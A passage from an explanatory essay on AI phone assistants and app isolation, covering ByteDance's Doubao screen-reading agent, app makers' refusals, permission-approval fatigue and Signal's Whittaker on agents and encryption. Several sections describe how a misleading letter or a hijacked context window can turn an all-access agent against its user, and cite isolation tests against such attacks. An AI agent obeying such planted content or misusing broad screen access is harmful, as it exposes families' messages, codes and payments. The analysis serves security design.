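On one type of formula, the specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the general solver. The test examples included a formula with its variables renamed and its parts reordered, and the agent had not been given one like it before. A general solver doesn't depend on earlier examples of the same arrangement. Almost all the specialists (97 per cent) contained some check for formulas that didn't fit, and most would not run on types they weren't made for. A medication app designed for pills should likewise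 reject a prescription for patches.

The specialists did less well in real systems. Green and colleagues tried them in five systems, and the specialists beat the existing tools on new jobs in only two. Making a specialist also takes time, so for most types a specialist was the best choice only when a user had more than about 2,000 formulas to solve.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, wrote all these specialized solvers. More than a hundred of them, bundled into a single general-purpose solver, then won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. So general AI can make narrow programs cheaply, and people may then combine them into something broad again. However, all the solvers in the comparison are narrow in the number of tasks a user can request, since they only solve formulas. The result shows that a very narrow program can beat a somewhat broader one, but it is weaker evidence about how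 a mail app compares with a general assistant.

Green and colleagues expect their method to work when a task has varied kinds of input, a measurable goal and answers that a computer can check efficiently. Finding a date that suits four people has a measurable goal and easily checked answers, but writing a tactful reply to the clinic has neither, because nobody has an exact measure of tact. Carlsmith adds that general training may be the only way to learn jobs for which there are few examples, such as designing a good railway system. Specialists therefore have the clearest advantage in jobs that ordinary software already does quite well. Broad training helps most with the jobs families would most like to hand over, such as dealing with letters.

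### Three thousand approvals a year

Linked apps would spare the grandson the typing, but they depend on him to read the permission requests. If the family runs ten errands like the clinic's each week, the linked apps would need 60 approvals a week, or 3,120 a year. If one of those requests is fraudulent, catching it by reading every request for ten seconds would take him almost nine hours a year.

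After a few hundred harmless requests, most people would probably approve the next one without reading it, as they do with cookie notices. If the grandson reads one request in five and always recognises a fraudulent one when he reads it, he has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the fraud. Each extra request may therefore protect him against one transfer but make him less attentive to all the others. The thief can also time the request for a busy moment or word it like earlier ones.

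Tests of IsolateGPT by Wu and colleagues showed that isolation still helps a user who approves every request, but whether the remaining attacks succeeded depended entirely on the user's answer.

It is better to ask the family only when ordinary rules can't decide. The operating system can always let the mail app send a date to the calendar, because a false appointment is easy to delete. It can also stop the mail app from ever sending door codes to strangers. That leaves the reply that lists the grandmother's medicines, and the payment, which needs confirmation only if the clinic isn't yet on the list of approved payees. Two requests per errand still add up to 1,040 a year, but each concerns something the grandson has a reason to care about.

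### The phone that used other apps

In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released an assistant on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone that avoided the copying by using other companies' apps as a person would. According to Scientific American, the Doubao assistant runs at the level of the operating system, where it can see the screen, fill in forms and book tickets. It simulates taps, so it needs no special connection to an app and no agreement with the app's maker. If it were given the clinic's letter, such an assistant could in principle open each of the four apps and do everything the grandson did.

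The phone cost 3,499 yuan, about $500, and the limited supply sold out immediately, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Within days, some owners couldn't log in to WeChat, the messaging and payment app that much of daily life in China depends on. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied taking direct action. Users then had similar trouble with the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game *Honor of Kings*.

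There was a plausible security reason. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) explains that the assistant imitated human use in ways that set off the apps' security controls. A bank can't easily tell whether a program tapping through its app belongs to the customer or to a thief. ByteDance responded by restricting what the assistant could do in financial apps, games and apps that pay users rewards.

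The dispute was also about consent, because the phone's owner had agreed to let the assistant use the apps but the apps' developers had not. In SMU's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall*, the computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham said he was surprised that ZTE had granted such deep permissions without asking the developers. He also pointed out that agents reduce the time people spend in an app, which cuts the app's advertising income. He thought the two sides could coexist if agents paid for access or shared their revenue.

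### Reading over the user's shoulder

Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, had a broader objection to agents of this kind. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it only on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it, including Signal. But the recipient's phone has to display the readable text, and an agent that can see the screen can read it too.

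At Davos in January 2026, Whittaker said agents were "breaking the blood-brain barrier between the application and the operating system", according to The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026). She was speaking about agents in general, not the Doubao phone. Because an agent can reach the data in every app, an attacker could hijack its context window, the text it is currently working with, instead of breaking the encryption. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports that she considers such agents structurally incompatible with end-to-end encryption.

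Her criticism also applies to the kitchen platform. The calendar still can't read the banking app's memory, and every app still has its own short list of permissions. But an assistant that can see every screen and press every button holds all those permissions at once, and a letter that misleads it can make it misuse any of them. Isolating the apps from each other therefore gives almost no protection against this attack.

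She is most clearly right about agents that read the screen. An agent that can only check whether a date is free on the calendar learns very little, and it never sees the family's messages. Whether an agent defeats the separation between apps therefore depends on how it gets its data. The Doubao assistant read the screen, which exposes the most.

### Asking the app makers

ByteDance launched a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on 14 September 2026, and a new Nubia phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. The assistant's ability to operate the phone was still in beta, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). Ma (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, gives the example of a user who says "Book me a car to the office". The assistant confirms the address, chooses a type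 of car and starts the order.

This time, ByteDance's Screen Automation Execution Protocol lets developers state whether agents may operate an app and set different rules for particular pages and actions. A clinic could let an agent look up available appointments but not open medical records. The protocol is more precise than the first phone's all-or-nothing access and follows the principle of least privilege more closely.

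Many developers refused. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) put the number of apps that had refused after 30 days of consultation at 151, while other outlets counted 155. Tencent's group accounted for 65 of the 151 and Alibaba's for 23, so these two ByteDance rivals made 58 per cent of the refusals. Two large banks and the three biggest telephone companies also refused.

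Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* reports that on 21 October ByteDance restricted the assistant's use of banking, payment and credit apps on its own initiative. By then the list had grown to 166 apps. People in the industry told the newspaper that banks worry an agent might see verification codes on the screen or make mistaken transfers that nobody can reverse. China has no settled rules on whether the bank, the customer or the technology company would pay for such a mistake.

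The list doesn't give the developers' reasons, and they probably had several. The refusals by banks fit the security explanation. But the list also includes DeepSeek, Kimi and other AI apps that compete with Doubao, and letting an agent type into a rival chatbot doesn't seem especially dangerous. UDN's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰* describes a commercial threat to apps, which is that nobody sees their advertisements or recommended products if an agent does the shopping. An app maker can therefore defend keeping apps separate for reasons unrelated to the user's safety, just as a company can merge apps for such reasons.

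The refusals bring back the inconvenience the phone was supposed to remove. The Hans India's *Fragmented apps, devices hinder agentic AI development in China* repeats an example from the website Lawfare, in which friends arrange a dinner on WeChat but an agent can't act on the plan because it can't read the message. An assistant excluded from the main messaging, shopping and payment apps could read the clinic's letter but not pay the clinic.

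Other Chinese companies connect their assistants to apps without simulating taps on the screen. UDN reports that Alibaba's Qwen assistant reaches the group's shopping, travel, map and payment apps through authorised interfaces, with the user's permission, and keeps a complete log of what it does. StepFun has signed agreements with nearly a hundred businesses for its own device, mostly for tickets, travel and local services. Both methods should be easier to check than simulated taps, because the app decides which requests to accept. However, Alibaba's method works smoothly partly because one group owns the apps, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn about this kind of integration.

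People in the industry quoted by UDN expect a compromise in which agents get access to food delivery, taxi and ticket services, while private contacts, payments and bank accounts stay closed or allow only limited operations. Demand for assistants that work across apps seems to be holding up. According to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*, ByteDance was preparing another agent that would plan and carry out tasks across apps, to compete with one from Meta that had gained more than 10 million users since September.

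### When inconvenience becomes dangerous

Using five separate apps is inconvenient, and this can also weaken the security that families gain from the separation, because they can respond by installing an agent that operates all five. They then have the weaknesses of both designs, since they still have to trust five developers and have added a program that can do everything.

The earlier calculation can show how many such families it would take to cancel the platform's advantage. There, losing everything counted as 1, and the five apps scored 0.0063 against 0.02 for an ordinary assistant. Suppose a hastily installed agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of giving a thief everything, because nobody designed the apps to work with it. Families who use it then score at least 0.05. If q is the share of platform owners who install one, the average score is

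average harm = (1 − q) × 0.0063 + q × 0.05

This exceeds the assistant's 0.02 once q is above 31 per cent. The 5 per cent is a guess, and a careful agent with narrow access would do much better. But a platform that is three times as safe as the assistant in the laboratory can be more dangerous in people's homes if a third of its owners find it too tiresome to use properly.

Inconvenience is therefore a safety problem, and the designers can reduce it without merging the apps. If the mail app offers to add the clinic's date to the calendar with one tap, and fills in the payment for the grandson to confirm, he no longer has to copy those six items. Neither feature requires a program that can see every screen. The designers should keep the confirmation step even if the grandson would rather skip it, because it gives him a chance to notice that the account number isn't the clinic's.
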